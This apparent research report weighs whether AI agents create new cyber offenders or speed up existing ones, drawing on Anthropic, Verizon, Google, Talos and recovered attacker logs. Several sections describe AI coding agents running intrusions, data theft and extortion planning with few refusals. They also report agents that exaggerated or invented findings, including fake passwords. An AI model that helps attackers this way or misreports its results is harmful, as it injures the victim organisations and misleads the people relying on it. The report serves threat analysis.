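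Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. No other technique was as strong a sign of a high score.

### Skill and the number of techniques

The median account used 16 techniques, and the number varied little with skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues suggest that using 16 techniques might have indicated a well-funded, technically mature operation five years ago.

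If this pattern holds, an investigator who finds traces of 16 techniques can no longer assume that the attacker was an expert. The number of techniques is also a poor guide to danger, since its correlation with the risk score was only 0.27. A state-linked espionage campaign with the maximum risk score of 100 used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more.

But the number of techniques was probably never a very good measure of skill. A single program that disguises itself, disables antivirus software and copies files uses three techniques, and someone can download and run it without understanding any of them. LockBit's affiliates got their programs by filling in a form. Guru and colleagues give no comparable figures from before AI, so their study cannot show that the link between skill and the number of techniques has weakened.

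Technical skill also correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. Leaving skill out hardly changed the ranking of the accounts, though this is partly because skill is only one of four factors that make up the 35 points for threat.

The skill ratings may not be very accurate. Claude assigned them based on each user's prompts and use of tools. An expert who types lazy requests may look like a beginner. A beginner may also look like an expert if Claude chose the tools, and this mistake could be common because 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, a coding agent that can run tools itself.

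Random errors in the ratings would make the correlation look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Guru and colleagues report no reliabilities. If they were 0.5 for skill and 0.8 for the rest of the score, the true correlation would be 0.28 / √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.44, and skill would matter a good deal more than the published figure suggests.

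Guru and colleagues also take the weak correlation as evidence that skill poorly predicts how much uplift a person gets from AI. But the score includes no estimate of what the person could have done without AI, so it does not measure uplift. An expert who has Claude steal passwords may score highly for a task the expert could have done alone.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to people using AI for more harmful activities, such as lateral movement and stealing stored passwords. They also saw more users with low or moderate skill use Claude inside victims' networks.

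Some other figures for these accounts suggest a smaller change in behaviour. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Searching for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and tool development by 12%. Lateral movement alone cannot explain the rise in risk. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose by 23 percentage points, but the 54 accounts that used lateral movement would make up only 13% of the second half, even if all of them were in it and the halves contained equal numbers of accounts.

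The share of accounts above a cut-off can also change a lot when many accounts score close to it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the average by about six points would increase the share from 33% to 56%.

The mix of accounts in the sample may have changed too. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to map, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. For example, the first half might have 100 accounts, 33 of them at medium risk or above. If the second half had the same accounts minus 41 low-risk ones, perhaps because investigators concentrated on more serious cases, the share at medium risk or above would rise from 33% to 56% (33 of 59) without anyone becoming more dangerous.

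Better models could also have raised the scores, because the vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do. Anthropic released more capable versions of Claude during the year, so the same people making the same requests might have scored higher by the end. That would be a real increase in risk without an increase in the number of offenders.

Most of the movement was from low to medium risk. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security incidents by the telecoms company Verizon, used an 11-month version of the same data with 793 users. Fewer than 1% of them, or at most seven, were in the high or critical categories.

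### Were the users new to crime?

The published data don't record whether the person behind an account had committed a similar offence before, and skill is a poor substitute for that information. Someone who has spent years attacking companies with rented ransomware may have little technical skill, and AI would make that person more productive. A laid-off programmer who turns to crime is a new offender with plenty of skill.

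The number of accounts may also differ from the number of people. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers use automated systems to register accounts and switch between them, so one person could appear several times. A group might also share a single account.

Someone who gets Claude's help with 16 techniques but never breaks into anything has not become a capable offender. The impact score cannot be used to identify such people because it includes potential harm as well as actual harm.

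The sample may leave out both the least and the most skilled people. Someone who asked one naive question and gave up would not have left enough detail to map. Experts can ask for help with harmless-looking pieces of a program, so Anthropic may never notice them. It is hard to say how these gaps affect the comparison between skilled and unskilled users.

The study's best evidence that AI creates new offenders is the increase in less skilled users working inside victims' networks. Anthropic argues that this work used to require technical knowledge, and that AI can now do it for people who lack that knowledge. If so, AI has begun to remove the main technical barrier that ransomware services left in place. But neither publication reports how many less skilled users did this, how many of the 54 accounts that used lateral movement belonged to them, or whether they succeeded. That information would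 be better evidence about new offenders than the overall risk score.

### Common techniques and actual breaches

Verizon used the data to test whether AI was helping attackers with unusual techniques. For each observation, it counted how many known malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue used the same technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique that at most one of them used. Verizon concludes that AI's main effect so far is "operational", meaning that it automates and scales up methods defenders already know how to detect.

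A common technique can still be new to the person using it, so this may not be a productivity effect. The teenagers who stole Kias, for example, used a crude method, but many were probably new to car theft. Verizon says that AI is lowering the barrier for less sophisticated attackers, but its count of existing tools can't be used to test that claim because it describes the techniques, not the people using them.

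Verizon also has data on breaches, which are closer to completed offences. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, but its share of actual breaches stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may improve less experienced groups' English without making their phishing more successful against organisations. The number of successful phishing attacks could still have risen if other kinds of breach grew as fast. The total number of breaches in Verizon's data did rise, to more than 22,000, but partly because Verizon collected data from more sources. The data also excludes scams against individuals, where better writing might help more.

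Attacks through software flaws rose from 20% to 31% of breaches. They also made up 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in, so AI may have contributed. But the median number of known, actively exploited flaws that an organisation had to patch also rose, from 11 to 16.

The two datasets also cover different periods. The breaches in Verizon's dataset end in October 2025, early in the second half of Anthropic's study period, so they provide little evidence of whether the later rise in risk scores led to more successful attacks.

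### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI and Google publish less detailed figures, and their descriptions of misuse mostly fit the productivity effect. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024. The total includes scams and political influence campaigns as well as hacking. OpenAI found that these users "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and that they did not gain new offensive abilities from its models.

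An old playbook can be new to its user, but OpenAI adds that the people it banned repeatedly built AI into their existing workflows, so they had probably done this kind of work before. In one case, described in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), users developed malware with ChatGPT and posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminal groups. Outside evidence like this can help identify established offenders. Anthropic uses some of it in its risk scores, but Guru and colleagues do not report how many accounts this evidence linked to known criminals. However, a count of networks is likely to miss beginners who work alone.

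Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, writes that attackers used Google's Gemini model mostly for productivity gains up to January 2025, and later began experimenting with malware that uses AI while it runs. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group again reported productivity gains, in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In May the group found that attackers, like other users, most often used AI for research and troubleshooting. It said that this both lowers the barrier to entry for complex operations and frees attackers' staff for strategy. Google gives no figures that would separate these two effects.

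By September the emphasis had moved towards weaker attackers, at least in the press. Townsend (2026) covered Google's next report under the headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. But a group with few resources may be highly skilled and have years of experience, in which case AI would be making an existing offender more productive.

Anthropic's data end in March 2026, and attackers' use of AI agents has continued to develop. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold", so the share of malicious users who rely on AI inside a victim's network may now be well above 6.5%.

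## Low-skilled attackers whose AI sessions were recovered

Anthropic's data on banned accounts don't show whether the less skilled users who worked inside victims' networks got what they wanted. For a few attackers, researchers can find out from the logs their AI agents left behind. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex usually save a log on the computer they run on, including what the user typed, the commands the agent ran and their output. If an attacker leaves that computer open to the internet, or runs the agent on somebody else's, researchers can use the log to follow the attack from start to finish.

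Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) calls these logs one of the clearest looks yet at how cybercriminals use AI. By contrast, a company that discovers a break-in can seldom tell whether a person or a model chose the commands. But even a complete log does not show what the attacker had done before, or could have done without the AI agent.

### Fourteen companies and "recon this"

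An intruder took over a server owned by a friend of the malware research group OALABS and used it to attack other organisations. The owner downloaded the intruder's files before cleaning the machine. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions, most with Claude Code and some with Codex. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026), the sessions document breaches of at least 14 companies.

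The attacker's instructions were seldom detailed. A typical one was "recon this", and flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a blog post about the case, quotes another in which he misspells "write" and "attacker". Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that Claude looked for services the target had exposed to the internet, identified weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them, checked that the access worked, and collected data and passwords.

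Claude carried out the parts of the ransomware script that involved getting into systems and copying valuable data. The attacker supplied the targets, the persistence and the servers, which he stole. His copy of Claude had belonged to a software developer whose server he broke into on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later he copied the whole server, including Claude, to a machine he controlled. His files contained other stolen copies of Claude.

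AhnLab's *Spread and Evolution of AI-Based Hacking Tools* argues that AI helps attackers only with particular steps, and that running the infrastructure for an attack still takes expertise. This attacker avoided much of that work by using other people's machines, but this also let OALABS obtain his logs.

Claude wrote a report on each successful break-in, with an estimate of what the stolen data might be worth. One report, titled "Goldmine", ranked the victims by value. Most of the agents' few refusals came at this stage, but the attacker eventually got a list of options, including extortion, selling the data, selling access to the networks and stealing money directly. The logs contain no sign that he earned anything from these.

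Whether he counts as a new offender therefore depends on the offence. He completed at least 14 unauthorised intrusions but no known extortion. This is roughly what we would expect from the eight-step calculation for a beginner who gets help with only the technical steps.

His history is also unclear. OALABS considers him unskilled, and he was certainly careless. He asked Claude to edit a CV that gave his full name and education, and he accidentally revealed his home internet address. But carelessness doesn't show that he couldn't hack, and he routinely broke into servers to steal AI agents, so he was not entirely new to intrusion. He used Claude for at least one of those thefts, so AI may have got him started. The wording of his prompts is not a reliable guide to his skill either, because OALABS thinks another AI model may have written some of them, according to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used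 Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*.

It is also hard to say what he could have done with ready-made tools. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that beginners used to be unable to exploit even a known flaw unless a better programmer had prepared the code, whereas Claude Code can write and run it on demand. But better programmers often did prepare it, and much of their code is free. He may have been able to break into some of the 14 companies with such code, but finding the right code for each target and getting it to work would have taken skills that his prompts show little sign of. He is therefore probably a new entrant to breaking into companies.

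The safeguards hardly slowed him down. Codex recorded one policy violation and Claude nine. BGR mentions only one request that he never got Claude to carry out, which was to steal data from the accounts of a particular person and their family. Both models were at least a generation behind the best available at the time.

### Vague goals and a large campaign

Cairn is a free program that coordinates several AI agents. The user gives it a starting point, such as a website, and a goal, such as gaining control of the server. The agents alternate between deciding what to try and adding what they find to a shared list. A person can add hints to the list, but does not have to.

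Some users leave Cairn's control panel open to anyone on the internet. In *Inside Cairn*, a report for the security company NorForge, Snorre Fagerland (2026) found more than 20 open panels that were probably in criminal use. All the operators seemed to want money. Fourteen of the panels appeared to belong to a single Chinese-speaking operation, and together they held more than 1,100 attack projects.

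Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes this operation to one person. It began on 25 September 2026 and targeted online shops in the US, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October its agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and breached over 100 companies, and the AI use had cost about $5,000.

Sanabria puts this at $4.17 per target and about $50 per success, with a failure rate of 90%. The Reuters totals give the same costs and a slightly higher failure rate:

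- cost per target = $5,000 / 1,200 = $4.17
- success rate = 100 / 1,200 = 8.3%
- cost per success = $4.17 / 0.083 = $50

All three are approximate. The campaign was still running, so some of the failures may have been unfinished attempts. The $50 covers only the AI, not servers or the operator's time.

The agents carried out nearly every step of the break-ins. The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and a successful intrusion typically took the agents about 23 hours. In one case, they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems and found a control panel with a subtle flaw. Fagerland told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond a beginner using other people's tools.

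Sanabria argues that the operators had almost no technical ability. They had left their panels open, and some typed goals as crude as "fetch credit cards". That may be true of some operators, but it doesn't fit the largest operation well. One of its typical tasks describes the targets as real shops with 200,000 to 1.5 million visits, and adds that a browser-automation tool had confirmed that they accepted orders. Somebody had set up a system to find suitable shops, test them and send them to 14 panels. AI may have built that system too, but whoever asked for it understood the business. This looks more like an existing offender becoming more productive than a beginner committing a first crime, though Fagerland reports nothing about the operator's past.

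The operation seems to have been collecting access to shops' payment systems to make money from later. Another operator stole a large number of credit card records, and a third tried to use agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. The people who typed "fetch credit cards" are better candidates for new entrants, and Sanabria notes that the agents did find cards. But selling stolen cards or charging them without getting caught is a separate task, and the panels don't record whether anybody did either.

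A breach could also be less serious than it sounds. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, told Reuters that the attackers had reached a standalone site with product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website run by an outside supplier. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had seen sensitive information. Reuters could not establish how much data the attackers took overall.

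Results with the same tool vary widely. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports a campaign in which Chinese-speaking attackers using Cairn got access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes another attack, in which agents failed for a day before exploiting a previously unknown flaw in medical imaging software. The more successful attackers may have chosen easier targets, given the agents better hints, counted smaller gains as successes or been better at hacking.

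### How much prior skill matters

Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, collected logs from attackers of varying ability. In August 2026 it concluded, in Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, that a person's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Its cases include these:

| Operator | Skill, as Talos judged it | What AI did | Result |
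|---|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service operator | Little understanding of programming | Wrote the attack software | A basic tool, with no confirmed attacks |
| Bulk emailer | Experienced with email, weaker at programming | Built and ran the mailing system | Sent mail, with constant faults |
| Security tester who may have strayed into crime | Junior to intermediate | Ran more than 500 commands | 1.9 million password guesses, none correct |
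| Password thief | Intermediate at running attacks, weaker at programming | Helped turn published attack code into an automated system | Data from 54 targets |
| Operators of the Hephaestus attack toolkit | Not rated, but presented as advanced | Ran intrusions unattended | Several organisations breached, mostly in Southeast Asia |

The denial-of-service operator is the most clearly a beginner. The operator's questions showed little understanding of how the software worked, and included complaints that hijacked devices failed to connect to it. The model supplied a basic version before it started to object, and the operator then had to argue with it over every repair.

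The operator already seemed to control almost 2,000 Android televisions, but Talos does not explain how. An operator who hijacked them without AI was already an offender of some kind. Booters already sell denial-of-service attacks, so AI added little if the operator only wanted to attack someone. It may have added more if the operator wanted to sell attacks, because a seller needs software that keeps working. Talos thinks the operator could start making money if the model cooperated, but found no evidence of income so far.

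The bulk emailer's case shows that the skill a beginner lacks need not be technical. The emailer often told the AI only "u do it" and left it to inspect the server, make the changes and test them. But the emailer knew how mail providers treat suspicious senders, and questioned a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived, which led the AI to look for its own mistakes. A beginner might have believed the report. The emailer's website had drawn complaints about harvesting people's contacts as early as 2009, so in this case AI made a long-standing operator more productive.

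Talos also describes people who used AI to look for security flaws that companies pay rewards for. These cases come closest to a comparison of skilled and unskilled people doing the same job. One apparently legitimate researcher wrote detailed instructions on which systems to test, which kinds of flaw to ignore and how to check each finding. The AI produced more than 40 findings, each with its own evidence. An apparent novice asked for critical flaws of every kind at once, and responded to poor results by telling the model to "be creative". Talos expects reports like the novice's to have little value.

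These cases make it plausible that skill matters, but they are weak evidence of how much. Talos chose them to illustrate a range of activity, so they are not a representative sample. It also judged people's skill partly from their results. For the password thief, it had no conversations and relied on instruction files, logs and the software itself. It rated the person's programming as novice to intermediate partly because the code was brittle and repetitive, but AI had helped to write that code. If poor output leads to a low skill rating, skill and output will appear correlated even if skill has no effect on output.

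Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation between skill and their risk score, but that score includes potential harm, while Talos describes what people accomplished. A beginner and an expert may both ask for something dangerous, but perhaps only the expert can get it to work.

The clearest evidence of income in the Talos report comes from an operator who mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, up to 582 at once. Payment records confirm that money reached the operator's wallet. The operator used AI to maintain servers, but the recovered conversations do not connect that use to the mining. Another operator's agent copied several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records from an app and prepared a withdrawal, but Talos does not report whether the money moved.

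### More easy targets than attackers

A failure rate of 90% would be ruinous if every attempt took a skilled person several days. It matters much less when an attempt costs $4.17 and needs no attention. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p, and each success earns v on average, the attacker makes a profit when

p × v > c, or v > c / p

In the campaign against online shops, the attacker needed to earn $50 per break-in (c / p) to cover costs. If only one attempt in 100 had succeeded, the attacker would have needed $417 per break-in.

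Sanabria argues that ordinary companies have been protected because easy targets far outnumber the criminals who might attack them. The two Uber hackers, for instance, used almost none of the working logins on their list. Most of the flaws that Cairn's agents found were basic ones that companies know how to prevent, such as pages that let anyone upload a malicious file. On this argument, attackers could do more damage without becoming more skilled, either because there were more of them or because each attacked more targets.

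The surplus of easy targets also means that nearly every successful beginner adds a victim to the total. If easy targets were scarce, beginners would often break into shops that experienced offenders would otherwise have attacked, and the number of offences would rise by less than the number of offenders.

However, the argument applies to experts as well, so a surplus of targets predicts more crime but not who will commit it. If experts were limited by time, agents that work through the night will multiply their victims too. The successful intrusions in the shop campaign took about 2,300 hours of agent time in three weeks, which is more than a person works in a year at 40 hours a week.

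The $50 figure also doesn't measure profit, because it covers only the break-in. If only one break-in in 20 leads to any money, that one has to bring in $1,000 to cover the cost of all 20, and the attacker has to know how to make money from the access. SharkNinja's product support site may have been easy to break into because it held nothing valuable.

A beginner who never earns anything from an intrusion could still leave the company open to a more skilled attacker who will. Sanabria notes that more capable criminals could take over the open Cairn panels or steal what the operators had stolen. AI agents may also be able to build on earlier work without a criminal's help, since RAND observed one model exploiting the progress a different model had made against the same target.

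The number of beginners who would try is unknown. AhnLab mentions a leak from the criminal chatbot WormGPT that exposed the details of more than 19,000 users. Many were probably just curious, but if 1% of them (about 190 people) each ran a campaign as large as the one against online shops, they would breach about 19,000 companies in total.

### Arrests in Japan

Police can establish a suspect's identity and training, which are usually not clear from logs. In May 2024, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man with no background in IT who had used several AI chatbots to write a form of ransomware in 2023. According to Japanese press reports, he said he had wanted to make money easily. A court gave him a suspended prison sentence that October.

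Police reported no victims. The man had completed only the first step of the ransomware script, preparing the software. But creating malware is itself a crime in Japan, so he counts as a new offender for that crime but not for extortion.

In February 2025 Tokyo police announced the arrests of three boys aged 14 to 16. They were suspected of using other people's passwords to open mobile phone lines with Rakuten and then selling the lines, reportedly for about ¥7.5 million in cryptocurrency. The boys had used ChatGPT to improve a program that tried the passwords automatically. Unlike the older man, they made money. They also seem to have already known some programming, and they had found buyers, so AI may only have made their program faster.

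### Careless people leave logs

Researchers find logs when attackers make mistakes, so attackers who are careful about security are probably under-represented. Fagerland saw no obvious state hackers among the open Cairn panels and assumes they know how to secure theirs. If careful attackers are also more skilled, recovered logs will make AI-assisted crime look more like the work of beginners than it is.

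However, carelessness is not a reliable sign of inexperience. Fagerland also found many panels that seemed to belong to professional security testers, who had left their clients' weaknesses exposed. A report in Claims Journal (2026) describes 28 chat sessions that a ransomware gang called Aur0ra had left on an exposed server. Sometimes the AI agent causes the exposure, rather than the user. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could see one operation because the attackers' AI agent had started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed everything in it.

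The recovered sessions probably over-represent beginners who succeeded. OALABS saw its attacker's logs only because he had broken into someone's server and launched further attacks from it. A beginner who asked an agent to hack a company, failed and gave up would have left the same kind of log on their own laptop, where no researcher would look for it. The 14 breached companies therefore show that a person with little apparent skill can get this far, but not how many others tried.

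## Experienced groups and lone operators working at team scale

Many of the attackers in the recovered logs were careless, and a few were probably beginners. AI companies and security firms have also described attacks by spies, established criminal groups and people with training in computer security. Anthropic concludes from several such cases in its September 2026 report that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers."

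This could mean that one skilled person can now do a team's work, which is mainly a productivity effect, or that an unskilled person can now do a skilled person's work, which creates new offenders. A year earlier, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, had claimed only the first. In an interview that OODA Loop quotes, he said that "if you're a sophisticated actor", you can now do alone what might once have taken a team.

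### Groups that were already capable

Espionage groups have long had to rebuild their malware each time security companies learn to detect it. One Russian operation had AI agents do this work. The agents checked whether security products detected the malware and altered it until the products no longer did. AI also ran much of the phishing, and the human operator mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. Anthropic thinks the operation belongs to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence, so the attackers were almost certainly skilled and experienced before they used AI.

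The main gain was speed. Anthropic says that attackers like these can now, "at least in theory", evade new detections faster than defenders produce them, but it gives no figures for how long rebuilding took before or after the group adopted AI. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign hit more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes targets that the group had only scouted or named in its plans. The group took email from at least eight.

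Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, reached more victims and worked faster. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for access keys that developers had left in them. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

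Anthropic adds that the people directing such attacks often may not understand the systems they have entered, and leave the details to the AI. Intruders who came across an unfamiliar system in a company network used to have to study it, find a specialist or give up. AI can therefore replace particular skills even for an experienced offender. We can also infer little about each affiliate from the collective's record, and some may have been new.

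An attacker with a clearer criminal history had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies. After a successful attack on an AI company, this person or group used similar methods against about 30 others in four days. Anthropic does not report how many of those attacks succeeded.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

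If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, each of them could in principle do the work of five to ten (1 / 0.2 to 1 / 0.1). The real gain was probably smaller. An agent that sends thousands of requests does a lot of work that a good hacker would have skipped, so its share of the activity is larger than the share of human labour it saved. People also had to check its results, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work.

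Few investigators have tried to estimate how much faster AI makes an attack. One estimate concerns Aur0ra, the ransomware gang that left 28 chat sessions on an exposed server. Its hackers had used the coding assistant Cursor against ten organisations, and Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) reports at least seven break-ins. According to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026), Eyal Sela of Gambit Security, the company that found the server, thinks AI made the hackers 30% to 50% faster. Someone who used to manage ten attacks a month would then manage 13 to 15. (If Sela meant that each attack took 30% to 50% less time, the figure would be 14 to 20.)

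Many of the agent's commands failed at first, and the hackers refined their instructions until some worked. They seem to have known what they were doing. CloudSEK (2026) examined the files of one Aur0ra affiliate, who compromised more than 20 organisations between April and July 2026 and gained deep access to 17. The affiliate had a private collection of hacking tools and used the same sequence of steps each time. CloudSEK saw Cursor in active use only in the final weeks, so this person was probably capable without it. (Gambit's chat sessions date from April and May, so the two companies may have studied different affiliates or different servers.)

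Another estimate is much higher. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports that, according to the security company Sygnia, a lone hacker used AI to finish in 72 hours a cloud attack that would normally have taken weeks. If "weeks" means two weeks, the attack was nearly five times as fast. Both figures are investigators' judgements, since nobody timed the same attackers without AI.

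### One person with many victims

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations within about a month. The victims included government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions, and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 (The Japan Times, 2025). Anthropic (2025) calls this "vibe hacking", in which a coding agent itself carries out the attack on the victim's network.

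LockBit's records allow a rough comparison with the period before such agents existed. One busy affiliate built 127 attacks in about 14 months, or about nine a month, though many of them probably failed. Seventeen victims in a month is therefore fast for one person, but perhaps not many times faster than a hard-working criminal could manage with a good ransomware service.

Check Point Research (2026) describes another lone operator, who compromised nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026.

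The strongest candidate for an unskilled person doing skilled work is a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause. In the spring of 2026 they attacked political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software providers, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. AI helped the hacktivist do more complex work as well as attack more targets. With Claude's help, they exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software and built a search engine, containing tens of millions of rows of personal data, to expose people linked to a political movement.

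Anthropic uses the case to argue that AI is turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for skilled attackers who keep at a target for months. But it doesn't report what this hacktivist could do before using AI. The person also built a tool that found exposed AI access keys, tested them and switched between them. Claude may have written much of the tool, but the idea for it suggests that the person already knew how online services work.

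Two members of a Chinese espionage group were undergraduates, but they had technical training. Both were studying at a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was being considered for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about 50 organisations, and Anthropic describes successful intrusions or data theft at three.

AI helped this group with specialist work. Its agents searched for flaws in security and network products around the clock, even while the operators were away, and one of these searches found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. Anthropic does not mention any earlier intrusions by the students, so they may have been new offenders, but they were not unskilled.

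### Agents left to work alone

Supervision would matter less if agents could complete attacks by themselves. The lone attacker whom Unit 42 studied, a self-described security researcher in China, went after more than 460 targets, using an agent running on DeepSeek for some attacks and conventional methods for others. The agent chose which flaws to exploit, downloaded attack code and looked for victims, but did not break into any systems. With conventional methods, the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

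Of these cases, this one comes closest to comparing one person's results with and without an autonomous agent, and the agent added no victims. But the two kinds of attack used different flaws against different targets, and the agent failed only because the servers it found had settings that blocked the attack. The attacks done "by hand" may also have involved AI. The attacker had given Codex full access to folders of attack code, and Unit 42 noticed an overlap between those folders and the successful attacks, though no chat logs survived.

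Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. That estimate seems high, since the agent checked the software versions of only about 40 systems, and hackers already had fast scanning programs.

An agent got further in an attack that the cloud security company Sysdig named JadePuffer. According to *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the agent entered one server through a known flaw, moved on to a company's production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a ransom note. When a login failed, it found the cause and fixed it in 31 seconds. Clark concludes that the barrier to carrying out a ransomware attack has fallen from skill to the cost of running an agent.

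However, the extortion was botched. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from technical documentation, but it is also a working wallet, and Clark cannot tell whether the model copied it from its training data or the operator controls it. An experienced extortionist would have taken care over both the key and the address, because victims pay to get their data back and the money has to reach the attacker.

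The agent may not have done all of the break-in either. It used the database's administrator password, which Sysdig did not see it steal, so a person may have supplied it. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could potentially do the same. That may be true, but that person would have destroyed a company's data without necessarily making any money.

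### Does AI replace skill or multiply it?

Most of these attackers either had relevant skill already or have an unknown past:

| Case | Known background | Targets and breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | Unclear | At least 17 breached |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | State-sponsored group | About 30 targeted, a handful breached |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | Probably an established state group | More than 20 targeted, email taken from at least 8 |
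| ShinyHunters affiliates | Established criminal collective | One breach alone exposed data from about 200 organisations |
| Chinese group with students | Computing courses, a security internship | About 50 targeted, at least 3 breached |
| Hacktivist | Unclear | 42 targeted, at least 14 breached |
| DeepSeek user | Security researcher | Over 460 attempted, 14 breached by hand, none by the agent |
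| JadePuffer | Unclear | One company's database destroyed |
| Aur0ra affiliate | Skilled, with private tools | More than 20 breached |

The success rates are not comparable, because a "target" can be anything from a name in a plan to a server under attack.

Anthropic cites the hacktivist, the financially motivated criminals and the Russian spy to support its claim about unsophisticated attackers. It says that each ran a campaign that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. But the spy doesn't fit that description, and at least some of the criminals were experienced. Anthropic also says that the attacks mostly used familiar methods, so by "sophisticated" it seems to mean large, fast and well organised. Its evidence supports the narrower claim that such attacks no longer need a large team.

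Anthropic measures uplift by speed, scale and depth. These measures show how much more an attacker does with AI, but not whether the attacker is a new offender. Someone who goes from two victims to 20 gains as many as someone who goes from none to 18, but only the second is a new offender. Depth comes closest to showing the difference because it can include things the attacker could not do before, but identifying those things requires knowing the attacker's earlier abilities.

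One reason to expect skill to matter is that somebody has to notice when the AI is wrong. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people checked the AI's work. By 2026 some attackers had automated part of this checking. One had agents retest every finding before acting on it, and the hacktivist used agents to vet findings from several AI models. If this works reliably, a beginner will be less likely to waste time on passwords the AI made up. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

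### What sceptics dispute

Some security researchers doubted that the 2025 espionage campaign had happened as Anthropic described. *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, published by heise, quotes Daniel Card calling the announcement a "marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could check. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler refuses to believe that attackers can get models to do things nobody else can.

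These objections have become weaker. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes technical traces for several cases, and in July Microsoft had separately described the Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests. According to Check Point Research, investigators also recovered records of the Mexican attacks, so the evidence for that case does not depend on an AI company's own monitoring. JadePuffer has less support because, as The Decoder points out, no victim, police force or other security firm has confirmed it, and Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks.

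According to CyberScoop, Beaumont also argued that existing tools could already do what Anthropic described. This objection still has force because the Chinese group relied mostly on free security software. The right comparison is with a skilled person using the same software without Claude, but nobody has published that comparison. Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters were both active before AI agents existed, so researchers could compare how many organisations each group breached per month before and after agents arrived, although changes in membership and targets would complicate the result.

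Selective reporting overstates how useful AI is to the average attacker. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. The busiest of several hundred criminals would look impressive even if AI had helped none of them, just as LockBit's busiest affiliates stood out from the rest.

High failure rates matter more in espionage than in the campaign against online shops, where attempts take little effort and any victim will do. A group that wants one ministry's secrets cannot make up for failing there by breaking into an unrelated company, and a clumsy attempt may alert the ministry.

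### AI in place of accomplices

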